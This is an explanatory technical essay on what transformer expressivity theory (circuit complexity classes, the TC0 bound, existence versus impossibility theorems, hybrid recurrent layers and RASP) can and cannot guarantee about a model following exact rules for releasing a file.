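# What transformer expressivity theory can and cannot guarantee about rule compliance

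## What expressivity theory studies, and four different claims about a rule

Expressivity theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which functions a neural network of a given design can compute for some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Most recent work concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models. Researchers treat a transformer as a device that reads a string of symbols and answers yes or no, and compare it with older models of computation such as automata, Boolean circuits and formal logics. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys this literature and distinguishes expressivity from trainability, which concerns what training produces. It describes expressivity as a prerequisite for trainability.

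Expressivity theorems are about what transformers can and cannot compute. For example, transformers can tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but they cannot carry out certain kinds of logical inference. For someone who wants a deployed model to obey a rule, such as releasing a file only under stated conditions, a "cannot" result is usually a sound warning within the theorem's assumptions, but a "can" result mostly isn't a sound reassurance, because of what each theorem establishes about weights.

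### What a transformer computes

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives 12 to 96 layers as a common range. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

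Attention is at heart a weighted average. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin start from, the output at position i is

a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j,

where x_j is the vector at position j and α_ij is the share of the average that it receives. To find the shares, the network computes a score for each pair of positions and passes the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that the shares are positive and add up to one. Suppose a position looks at three entries with scores 2, 0 and 0. The shares come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the result is close to a copy of the first entry. If the three scores are equal, each entry gets a third and the result is a plain average. So one mechanism can look something up or, by averaging ones and zeros, measure how often something occurs. Theorists call this soft attention. Some theorems replace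 it with hard attention, which picks out a single position and ignores the rest, because that version is easier to analyse.

In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts one final vector into an output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard convention for yes-or-no questions, in which the network computes a number between 0 and 1 and accepts the input if that number is at least one half. A chatbot instead produces a probability for each possible next token, but comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gives the same kind of decision. A forward pass is one run from input to next output, with no intermediate text. It is deterministic, but a system that samples its tokens at random may still give different answers to the same question.

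A transformer's weights stay fixed after training. The same weights must handle a log of ten entries and a log of ten thousand, because the transformer's specification does not include the length of the input.

### Five rules for releasing a file

Suppose a model guards a file, and each request comes with a log of events, which is a string w over a finite alphabet of entry types. A rule is a function f that maps each log to 1 (release) or 0 (withhold). The model complies on a set of logs if its answer equals f(w) for every w in the set. This definition assumes that the rule's meaning is already settled. A demand such as "release the file only if it would be appropriate" comes with no agreed f, and a theorem about a particular f can't show that f captures what the rule's author meant.

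The five rules below do have an exact f. The last column applies them to one short log: lock, approve, press, refuse, unlock, refuse, press, press.

| Rule | Release the file if | Name in the literature | Answer on the sample log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | an approval appears anywhere | ANY | release |
| Majority | approvals outnumber refusals | MAJORITY | withhold (one against two) |
| Latest switch | the most recent lock or unlock entry is "unlock" | flip-flop language | release |
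| Toggle | the number of switch presses is odd | PARITY | release (three presses) |
| Clause | the if-then clauses in the prompt lead to "release" | Horn inference | depends on the clauses |

Following the latest-switch rule requires remembering one bit. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced the flip-flop language for language models. Its strings consist of write, read and ignore instructions, each followed by a bit, and the bit after a read must match the bit after the most recent write. In the latest-switch rule, "lock" writes a 0, "unlock" writes a 1, the model ignores everything else, and the decision about the file is the read. Every flip-flop string starts with a write, so the log must start with a lock or unlock entry.

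With the clause rule, the input contains part of the policy. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. An input contains some facts, some clauses of the form "if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then B", and a query. The query is provable if it is one of the facts, or if it is the conclusion of a clause whose conditions are all provable. For example, an input might contain the facts "the owner asked" and "the audit passed", and the clauses "if the owner asked and the audit passed, then the request is cleared" and "if the request is cleared, then release". Forward chaining applies every clause whose conditions are all among the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. It derives "the request is cleared" in the first round and "release" in the second, so the proof depth is two. Clauses of this kind are called Horn clauses,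 after the logician Alfred Horn.

All five functions accept logs of any length, although every real system has a maximum. Strobl and colleagues give two reasons for allowing any length. Fixing a maximum makes every language finite, which removes the distinctions between easy and hard rules. The maximum also keeps growing, and they cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of only 2 to 50 symbols. In principle, a big enough network could store the answer for every log up to some length in a table. But for logs of 100 entries with two entry types, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, so a model that complies at that length must have something more compact than a table.

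### Boolean circuits and four complexity classes

Theorists classify how hard a rule is by the kind of machinery that can compute it. The kind that fits transformers best is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of input bits or other gates' outputs, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how many steps must happen one after another, even when many gates work in parallel. Transformers resemble circuits in this respect because they do much of their computation in parallel within each layer and have a fixed number of layers.

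A single circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a rule needs a family of circuits, one per length. Without a requirement that the circuits be related, some families solve problems that no algorithm can, because no algorithm has to be able to construct the circuits. Theorists therefore usually require uniformity, meaning that a program with very limited memory or time can describe the circuit for each length. In all the circuit classes below, the number of gates grows at most polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

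AC0 contains the rules that constant-depth circuits can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. The approval rule needs only one OR gate, which checks whether any position holds an approval. The latest-switch rule is also in AC0. For each position, a small group of gates checks that the entry is "unlock" and that no later entry is "lock". One OR gate then checks whether any position passed.

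TC0 adds threshold gates, which check whether at least k, or at most k, of their inputs are 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of an "at most 3" gate, which outputs 0 on the input 110011 because four of the six bits are 1. The majority rule is in TC0 because it only compares two counts. The toggle rule is also in TC0. For each odd number k, one gate checks for at least k presses, another checks for at most k, and an AND gate combines them to detect exactly k presses. An OR gate over all odd k then detects any odd number of presses. This circuit has depth three at every input length. Neither majority nor toggle is in AC0, a classic result from the 1980s.

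NC1 allows depth to grow logarithmically with n and limits each gate to two inputs. One problem in NC1 is to read a log of rearrangements of five cups and decide whether every cup ends up where it started. A circuit can merge neighbouring entries into single rearrangements, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 entries take ten rounds. Strobl and colleagues report that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple translation. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, and most complexity theorists believe they are not.

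P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The clause rule is in P because each useful round of forward chaining proves at least one new statement, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of statements. But each round may depend on the one before. With the clauses "if A₁ then A₂", "if A₂ then A₃" and so on, forward chaining proves one new statement per round. Horn inference is complete for P, so a constant-depth shortcut for all of its instances would give a constant-depth shortcut for every polynomial-time problem.

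AC0 is contained in TC0, TC0 in NC1, and NC1 in P, but only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that whether TC0 equals P is still an open question, so every statement that puts the clause rule beyond TC0 depends on the assumption that the two differ. These classes matter for compliance because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass, under modest assumptions about numerical precision, computes nothing outside TC0.

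### Four claims and their quantifiers

T_θ is the transformer with weights θ, Θ is the set of all weight settings of the architecture, and X is a set of inputs. "Transformers can follow this rule" could mean several things, and its denial can also be stated exactly.

| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expressible | ∃θ ∈ Θ ∀w ∈ X: T_θ(w) = f(w) | some weights are right on all inputs |
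| Inexpressible | ∀θ ∈ Θ ∃w ∈ X: T_θ(w) ≠ f(w) | all weights fail on some input |
| Learned | training returns θ̂ with Pr[T_θ̂(w) = f(w)] ≥ 1 − ε, for w drawn from D | training returns weights that are right on typical inputs |
| Robust | for this θ̂, ∀w ∈ A: T_θ̂(w) = f(w) | these particular weights are right on every input an adversary may choose |

The first line quantifies over the weights before the inputs, so the same weights must work for every input in X. A weaker claim lets the weights depend on the length of the input. Strobl and colleagues point out a few published constructions that do this, and note that anyone learning such transformers from data would need a different one for each maximum length. A reader who sees only the headline "transformers recognise L" can't tell which version the theorem proves.

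The set X matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues restricted the clause rule to problems with at most 30 propositions, 120 clauses and a proof depth of six. They proved that a version of BERT, an early transformer language model, with n layers has weights that solve every such problem needing up to n − 2 steps of reasoning. They also constructed the weights for a standard-sized BERT and ran it, and it was right on all problems up to depth ten. Merrill and Sabharwal list Horn-clause satisfiability among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly, assuming that TC0 and P differ. This is essentially the same problem, because a query follows from the facts and clauses exactly when adding its negation makes them contradictory. The results don't conflict, because Zhang and colleagues' result concerns a bounded set of inputs, while Merrill and Sabharwal's concerns inputs of all sizes.

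The learned claim is about inputs drawn from a distribution D and allows an error rate ε. *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) distinguishes three ways it can fail: there are too few examples to identify a good function, the data suffice but finding good weights is computationally intractable, or the architecture cannot represent a good function. Expressivity theory addresses only the third.

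The robust claim replaces the distribution with a set A of inputs that an adversary can produce, and someone has to specify that set. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that ordinary shifts in the data do not supply. For the file log, A might contain every log that an outsider can produce by pressing the switch and adding harmless entries, but without forging an approval. The approval rule is easy to state and the right answer is the same for every log in A, but the model has to give that answer on all of them, including strange logs that no training set would contain.

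### What an impossibility theorem covers, and what an existence theorem does not

An inexpressibility theorem covers every choice of weights in Θ, including the weights θ̂ of any trained model of that architecture, so some input in X makes that model break the rule. More data, a better optimiser or another round of fine-tuning won't help, because each only selects a different member of Θ. A fixed system prompt won't get around the TC0 bound either, because the whole computation stays inside TC0 when the same text is put in front of every input.

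The theorem covers only models that fit its assumptions, so a theorem about hard attention does not apply to a network that uses soft attention. For example, hard-attention theories imply that transformers cannot express the majority rule. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that small soft-attention transformers learned the rule and still followed it on inputs longer than those in training. The TC0 bound describes a single forward pass, so it does not cover written reasoning steps.

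Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their negative results are asymptotic and concern exact solutions, so a transformer may well solve small instances. But it must still err on infinitely many inputs, so for any given length, it errs on some longer input. If it erred on only finitely many, one could add those exceptions to its circuits as a finite list, and the patched circuits would compute a function that the theorem excludes. These errors could be extremely rare, and an operator can't tell from the theorem alone whether the first one appears at a hundred entries or at a hundred million.

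An existence theorem, by contrast, establishes that Θ contains at least one compliant setting, but not whether θ̂ is one. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026), which proves an existence theorem for a different kind of system, states explicitly that the theorem does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the weights it constructs. In the paper's experiments, training ended far from those weights. Many settings can compute the same function, so the trained weights could still be correct, but the construction doesn't guarantee that they are. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) notes that much past work has studied which functions the architecture can represent, but little has studied whether such solutions are learnable.

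The toggle rule has theorems of both kinds. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed that it is expressible by constructing a transformer that recognises PARITY perfectly. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer computes it and gave a four-layer construction with soft attention and fewer impractical assumptions. An engineer therefore knows without testing that a one-layer model breaks the toggle rule on some log, but knows only that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to a four-layer model. Altabaa and colleagues report that the transformers they trained on PARITY failed to fit even their training data. Their main test of learning used four-layer models, which match the construction in depth but not in every detail. They point to the difficulty of optimisation, rather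 than expressivity, as the obstacle.

Training can also make the learned claim true but leave the robust claim false. Besides writing down correct weights for the clause rule, Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 random problems, set some aside for validation and testing, and trained the same kind of BERT on the rest. On new problems from the same generator, its accuracy was at least 95.5 per cent at every depth. On problems of depth six from a second generator, it fell to 57.3 per cent, not far above guessing. Both generators could produce every problem in the space, and the correct answer did not depend on which one had produced the problem. The model had picked up statistical cues, such as the fact that problems with more clauses tend to have provable queries. An adversary who knows nothing about circuits could try the obvious attack of padding the prompt with irrelevant clauses.

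Better training can narrow this gap. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) paired nearly identical problems that had opposite answers, trained the model on both direct answers and written derivations, and let it attend in both directions within the problem statement. In sufficiently deep models, direct answers were then nearly as accurate as written reasoning across different kinds of problem, though not on proofs deeper than those in training. The existence theorem for the clause rule held in Zhang and colleagues' setting both before and after this work, and no one could have used it to predict which training recipe would do better.

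A two-layer transformer can represent the latest-switch rule, and the models that Liu and colleagues trained could look perfect on held-out samples from the training distribution. But they made sporadic errors on logs with unusually many or unusually few ignored entries. The best remedies cut these errors by a factor of ten, but none eliminated them. A one-layer recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, made no errors in any of 100 training runs. Liu and colleagues counted any accuracy below 100 per cent as a failure. That is severe for a benchmark, but the robust claim requires it, because an adversary who finds one log that the model gets wrong can submit it every time.

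## Can one forward pass compute the rule?

A single forward pass can compute only rules in TC0, whatever the weights, as long as the values inside the network are short enough. Merrill and Sabharwal set the limit at c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens, c is any constant and the logarithm is to base 2. For an input of about a million tokens, log n is about 20. With a few times 20 bits, a position can store its own number and point to some other positions, but it can't store the whole input. Information about a long input therefore stays spread over many positions, and the network has only a fixed number of layers to combine it.

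### How a circuit simulates a transformer

For each input length, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a threshold circuit that gives the same output as the transformer. They build it from lookup tables and adding circuits.

A small lookup table can compute any function that reads only c log n bits, because such a function has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. A separate AND gate recognises each possible input, and one OR gate per output bit collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. With the NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth three, and its size grows as a fixed power of n. For example, if n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function reads 20 bits and the table has n² = 1,048,576 rows. A table for the whole log would be exponentially large, so the method works only on small pieces of the computation.

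Attention also has to add n numbers, one from each position, which together have too many bits for a lookup table. Threshold circuits can add them in constant depth, written d⊕. The numbers are in floating-point form, m × 2^e, so the circuit first shifts each one into an integer. The exponents are short enough that these integers have only polynomially many bits. The circuit then adds the integers exactly and cuts the total back to c log n bits. No other part of the simulation needs gates that count.

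A layer of the transformer then takes five stages.

| Stage | Circuit | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions | table | 3 |
| Add the scores for each position to get the normalising total | sum | d⊕ |
| Multiply each vector by its share of the attention | table | 3 |
| Add the weighted vectors | sum | d⊕ |
| Combine the results with the old vector in the feed-forward network | table | 3 |

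The circuit handles all positions in parallel, so they add to its size but not to its depth. Each layer contributes 9 + 2d⊕, and the input layer needs one more table, of depth 3. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

The circuit depth is 111 + 24d⊕ for 12 layers and 867 + 192d⊕ for 96 layers. The formula does not include the input length n, so the depth stays the same however long the log gets, as TC0 requires.

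The argument assumes nothing about the scoring function or the feed-forward network except how many bits they read and write, so it covers every weight setting and extends to designs that are not transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate, but do not prove, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### Uniformity, and what higher precision changes

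So far, the construction shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each length. Without uniformity, as the first section noted, such circuit families can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, suppose the right answer for every log of length n is "release" exactly when the n-th computer program eventually halts. All logs of the same length then have the same answer, so the circuit for that length can have it built in.

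Merrill and Sabharwal therefore prove a second version, in which a program with only O(log n) bits of memory prints the circuit for each n. The program loops over layers, positions and table rows, and stores little more than its counters. It pads the parts to equal size so that it can calculate any gate's number. To fill in the tables, it must evaluate the network's small functions within the same memory limit, which is possible for standard feed-forward networks. This version places the transformer's computation in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and L lies inside P.

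A stricter kind of uniformity can make an impossibility result unconditional. The permanent of a matrix is the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus signs, and it seems much harder to compute. Merrill and Sabharwal first listed it among the problems that transformers cannot solve if a standard conjecture holds. They then tightened the bound in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) to a class that provably does not contain the permanent, so the conjecture was no longer needed. No such proof is known for the clause rule.

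*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound from logarithmic precision to any polynomial number of bits. Tables would have exponentially many rows at that precision, so Chiang replaces them with known TC0 circuits for multiplication and division, and approximates exponentials and square roots by cutting off their Taylor series. Sums are harder because the exponents can now be so large that shifting everything to integers would take too many bits. The circuit instead groups numbers of similar size and adds each group exactly. The group with the largest total determines the rounded answer, except that the sign of the next group can break a rounding tie.

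Unlimited precision removes the bound in Merrill and Sabharwal's general model, where the scoring and feed-forward functions can be anything. The input layer could encode entry j as a single binary digit at place j of a number. One attention step would then add these numbers into one whose digits record the entire log, and an arbitrary feed-forward function could map that number to the right answer for any rule.

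Extra precision helps much less when feed-forward networks are limited to standard operations, as real ones are, than when they can compute arbitrary functions. Chiang considers transformers with average-hard attention, which attends to the highest-scoring position and averages over ties. These stay in TC0 even with exact arithmetic if their weights are rational and they omit the normalisation step that rescales vectors in most models. Each layer multiplies the number of bits by roughly n, so a fixed number of layers needs only polynomially many. For exact soft attention, the result depends on the margin, the distance between the network's output and the boundary between yes and no. If the margin is at least 2^(−n^k) on every input, for some fixed k, the rule is in TC0. An exact soft-attention transformer could therefore escape the bound only if, for every k, it decided some logs by a margin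 smaller than 2^(−n^k), and no deployed model computes with anything like that accuracy.

### Hard attention and constant precision

Restricting the network gives tighter bounds. If attention selects a single position, a circuit can simulate the transformer without averaging, using only AND, OR and NOT gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such hard-attention transformers recognise only languages in AC0, even with unlimited rational precision. If they also attend only to earlier positions and have no other information about position, they recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are those that first-order logic can define using only the order of the symbols, with statements such as "some unlock entry has no lock entry after it".

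In this setting, a transformer can express the latest-switch and approval rules but not the majority and toggle rules. It can't express the clause rule either, and that result doesn't depend on a conjecture, because AC0 is provably smaller than P. But the result applies to hard attention, which deployed models don't use.

Soft attention with a constant number of bits is also limited to AC0, according to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. This limit depends on how the network rounds. If it rounds after every addition, a running total eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) instead assume that the network computes each average exactly before rounding it. Their upper bound is a logic with counting, which can compare the number of approvals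 with the number of refusals. The order of these steps matters for the majority rule. If each approval scores −1, each refusal +1 and everything else 0, the exact average is negative precisely when approvals outnumber refusals. Rounding it down keeps it negative, however long the log is.

A theorem that assumes constant precision may not matter at the input lengths people use. If the network stores its attention shares in a fixed format, equal shares of 1/n across n tokens round to zero once n is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that this happens only at around 10⁸ tokens in 16-bit floating point, and beyond 10⁴⁰ in bfloat16, so they regard logarithmic precision as the better model of practical transformers. In an 8-bit format, however, they put the limit at about 2,048 tokens. An operator who compresses a model to 8 bits may therefore make the constant-precision theorem relevant,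 although a system that keeps its attention sums at higher precision would avoid the problem.

### Recurrent layers take a model beyond TC0

The simulation also assumes that the network consists of attention and feed-forward layers. Several recent language models mix attention with recurrent layers, which pass a state from each token to the next. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model of this type, in which three out of four layers are recurrent. The model needed 49 per cent fewer training tokens than a comparable transformer to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so developers have reasons unrelated to rule-following to adopt such designs.

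The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid store their state in a matrix S. At token t, the layer updates it by

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the vectors k_t and v_t come from the current token, k_t has length one, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1. The factor 2 turns out to be important. Take k_t = (1, −1)/√2 and let α_t and β_t approach their upper limit of 1. The matrix that multiplies the old state is then

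(0 1; 1 0),

with the semicolon separating its rows. It swaps the two columns of the state. Two swaps restore the original order, so a layer that swaps at every press and does nothing otherwise follows the toggle rule. Without the factor 2, the matrix becomes (½ ½; ½ ½), which averages the two columns and so loses track of which was which. In technical terms, the factor allows the matrix to have negative eigenvalues.

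The toggle rule is in TC0, so it does not show a difference between the two architectures. The cup problem from the first section does, if TC0 and NC1 differ. Its log can consist of swaps among five cups, which the recurrent layer can apply one after another. The problem is complete for NC1, so under that assumption no transformer solves it in a single pass at all lengths.

Merrill and colleagues also designed a task that requires both abilities. The input contains a long string of bits, five pointers into it and a list of swaps among the pointers, and the model must output the bit that the first pointer ends up on. Recurrent layers alone fail because their state is too small to hold a long string. Attention alone also fails, under the same conjecture, because it can't track the swaps. A hybrid can solve the task, for instance by composing the swaps and then looking up the bit. In small training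 experiments, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the inputs grew.

Which bound applies to a hybrid model depends on the details of its recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues note that the older recurrent designs S4 and Mamba stay within TC0, and that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the same type of recurrent layer as Olmo Hybrid but without the factor 2, so the swap construction does not carry over to these three models. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not carry over to them either, because it has no step for a state that passes through all n tokens. Applying the TC0 bound to a deployed system requires knowing what its layers are, which some developers don't publish.

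Adding recurrence doesn't solve the problem with the clause rule. Merrill and colleagues cite an upper bound for these recurrent layers within L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Attention layers with logarithmic precision are also in L, and so is any fixed number of L computations run in sequence. A hybrid that handled every clause set in one pass would therefore show that L equals P, which most complexity theorists also doubt.

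### Where the five rules fall

The four simpler rules are all in TC0. The first section showed this with circuits, but the logic that Merrill and Sabharwal use makes it easier to check a new rule. A sentence in this logic describes positions in the log. It can use "some position" (∃), "every position" (∀) and "at least half of the positions" (M), compare positions, and read the binary digits of a position's number. These are enough to define "exactly k positions" (∃^k) and a majority among only the positions that satisfy some condition, which is written here after a bar. If a single sentence defines a rule for logs of every length, the rule is in TC0, because each quantifier becomes a layer of OR, AND or threshold gates.

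| Rule | Sentence | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | ∃i approve(i) | some entry is an approval |
| Majority | ¬M i (refuse(i) \| approve(i) or refuse(i)) | refusals are less than half of the approvals and refusals |
| Latest switch | ∃i (unlock(i) ∧ ¬∃j (j > i ∧ lock(j))) | some unlock has no later lock |
| Toggle | ∃k (odd(k) ∧ ∃^k i press(i)) | the number of presses is some odd k |

Here odd(k) means that the last binary digit of k is 1. On the sample log with three presses, k = 3 makes the last sentence true.

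The clause rule doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because there is no obvious way to express the repeated rounds of forward chaining in a sentence with a fixed number of quantifiers. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that when the elements of the input have an order, first-order logic with an added operator for this kind of repetition can express exactly the problems in P.

To see why Horn inference is complete for P, consider an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm. For inputs of a given length, one can unroll its run into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, whose depth may also grow with n. Each wire x in the circuit then gives two statements, "x is 1" and "x is 0". An AND gate with inputs a and b and output g becomes three clauses:

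- if a is 1 and b is 1, then g is 1
- if a is 0, then g is 0
- if b is 0, then g is 0

A NOT gate becomes two clauses, and an OR gate becomes three. The facts give the values of the input wires, and the query is the statement that the output wire is 1. Forward chaining evaluates the circuit gate by gate, so it proves the query exactly when the algorithm outputs yes.

An AC0 circuit can carry out this translation. If a transformer that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions decided every clause set correctly in one forward pass, we could put the translation in front of its TC0 circuit and get a constant-depth threshold circuit for the original algorithm. The same construction would work for every algorithm in P, so no such transformer can decide every clause set correctly in one pass unless TC0 equals P.

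The conclusion depends on the clauses being part of the input. If a company fixes its policy, with a finite list of clauses and possible facts, the answer depends only on which of those facts appear in the log. A finite table can list every answer, so the rule is in AC0 even if the policy has a hundred clauses. The obstacle appears when users or other systems can supply clause sets of any size.

Prompts that contain only shallow policies also avoid the obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that correctly evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d when given the circuit and an input in its prompt. Each level of the circuit takes two transformer layers. One looks up the values of the earlier gates that each gate refers to, and the other averages those values and compares the result with the gate's threshold. A policy written as such a circuit can have any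 number of conditions, as long as its depth is at most d. The weights in this construction are set by hand, so it shows that a transformer can express this computation, not that it would learn to do so in training.

The table below collects the verdicts for one forward pass.

| Assumptions | Bound | Approval, latest switch | Majority, toggle | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, order only | exactly star-free | expressible | impossible | impossible |
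| Hard attention with position information | within AC0 | not ruled out | impossible | impossible |
| Soft attention, constant precision, rounding after each addition | within AC0 | not ruled out | impossible | impossible |
| Soft attention, logarithmic or polynomial precision | within TC0 | not ruled out | not ruled out | impossible unless TC0 = P |
| Attention with Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers, logarithmic precision | within L | not ruled out | not ruled out | impossible unless L = P |

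### What the verdict on the clause rule leaves out

The verdict for soft attention depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 differs from P. AI systems settled many open questions in complexity theory during 2026, so this could change. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about approximate solutions, but no separation of TC0 from P. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as the algebraic analogue of separating P from NP, but the proof concerns a different kind of circuit and does not separate TC0 from P. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, because NP contains both TC0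 and P.

A proof that TC0 differs from P would make the result unconditional, but it would not identify the first input length at which the transformer fails, because the constants in the theorem are enormous. Suppose each position holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, for a total of 65,536 bits. At an input length of about a million tokens, the constant c must then be about 3,277, and a table for a single vector has n³²⁷⁷ rows. That is polynomial in n, as the proof requires, but a circuit of this size could also store the answer to every clause set of several thousand bits. Chiang's arithmetic circuits are far smaller, but they don't give a failing length either. Finding one would require a proof of how large a constant-depth circuit for Horn inference must be at each length.

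The verdict also gives little information about how often the model is wrong. A stronger conjecture, that constant-depth threshold circuits can't compute Horn inference even without uniformity, would give slightly more. If it holds, then by the patching argument from the first section, the number of clause sets the model gets wrong can't stay below any fixed power of n. But there are exponentially many inputs of length n, so the errors could still be too small a share for random testing to find. Merrill and Sabharwal add that some negative results extend to approximate solutions, in cases where complexity theorists have proved that approximation is also hard.

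Some lower bounds for transformers do not depend on an unproven conjecture. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied models in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in current chatbots. The task is to compose L functions given as tables in the input. A file system with chains of delegation would pose a similar problem. The request names a person, one table lists that person's deputy, the next lists the deputy's deputy, and so on for L lookups. They proved that for any constant L, a transformer with L layers can do this only if its width grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the input length n. Width here means the number of attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel in a layer) times the length of the vectors times the number of bits per value. The proof limits how much information the positions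 can pass to one another through L layers.

This theorem is stronger than the TC0 result in that it is unconditional and ties failure to a model's depth and width, which an engineer can read from its specification. It is much weaker in another respect, because one more layer makes the same task easy, whereas the TC0 result on the clause rule applies to every fixed number of layers. The lower bound also depends on each position attending only to earlier positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a similar result for transformers that attend in both directions would imply new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit, and that this would be a technical breakthrough. Neither theorem applies unchanged to a model that writes out reasoning steps before it answers.

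### Why "in TC0" means only "not ruled out"

The TC0 theorem does not settle whether a transformer can compute the majority and toggle rules. It proves only that everything a transformer computes is in TC0, so a transformer may still be unable to compute a rule that is in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal write in their paper on logic that they believe there are many sentences of their logic that transformers cannot evaluate, and that an exact description of what transformers compute is still an open problem.

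The gap exists partly because TC0 allows circuits with n¹⁰ or even n¹⁰⁰ gates, while an attention layer compares only about n² pairs of positions. Merrill and colleagues cite a result that closes the gap by padding the input with polynomially many blank tokens, which give the network more room to compute. Transformers with average-hard attention then recognise exactly TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report another exact match, for transformers whose vectors grow with the input length. Deployed models differ from both kinds of transformer because they have fixed-length vectors and usually receive no padding.

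The simulation also covers networks with arbitrary scoring and feed-forward functions, while a real layer scores pairs by a dot product and has a small feed-forward network of a particular shape. So a real transformer may be unable to compute a rule that is easy for the general model. TC0 also includes circuits of every constant depth, but any given transformer has a fixed number of layers. For example, the toggle rule has a threshold circuit of depth three, but no one-layer transformer computes it. To show that a particular architecture can follow a rule in TC0, someone has to write down weights that do.

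## Writing the rule as a program and compiling it into weights

Writing a transformer's weights by hand is slow and error-prone, so several researchers have designed small programming languages in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer does. A compiler can then translate a program into weights. Once the compiler is proved correct, every program proves that some transformer computes the same rule.

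### RASP and Tracr

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Given a log of n entries, a RASP program works with lists of n values, one per position, and with n × n tables of true/false values. Some operations act on each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. One such operation could turn the log into a list with a 1 at every approval and a 0 elsewhere.

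The operations select and aggregate move information between positions and together mirror an attention head. Select compares a value at each position with a value at every position and marks the pairs that pass a test, such as "equal" or "less than". For each position, aggregate then averages the values at the positions marked for it. If select marks each position's own value and all earlier ones, aggregating the list 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. RASP can also count the positions marked for each position.

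These operations are enough for the latest-switch rule:

1. At each position, count the lock and unlock entries up to that point.
2. From the last position, select the lock or unlock entry that has the same count.
3. Aggregate a list that has a 1 at every unlock entry and a 0 elsewhere.

On the sample log (lock, approve, press, refuse, unlock, refuse, press, press), the counts are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2. The last position has a count of 2, and the only lock or unlock entry with that count is the unlock in fifth place. The average is therefore 1, and the answer is "release".

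A RASP program doesn't by itself prove anything about a standard transformer. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) list three ways RASP assumes too much. Its attention averages over exactly the selected positions, while soft attention gives every position some weight. Its select operation can apply any test to a pair of values, while an attention head scores pairs by a dot product. Its position-by-position operations can be any computable function, while a feed-forward network of fixed size can compute only some of these.

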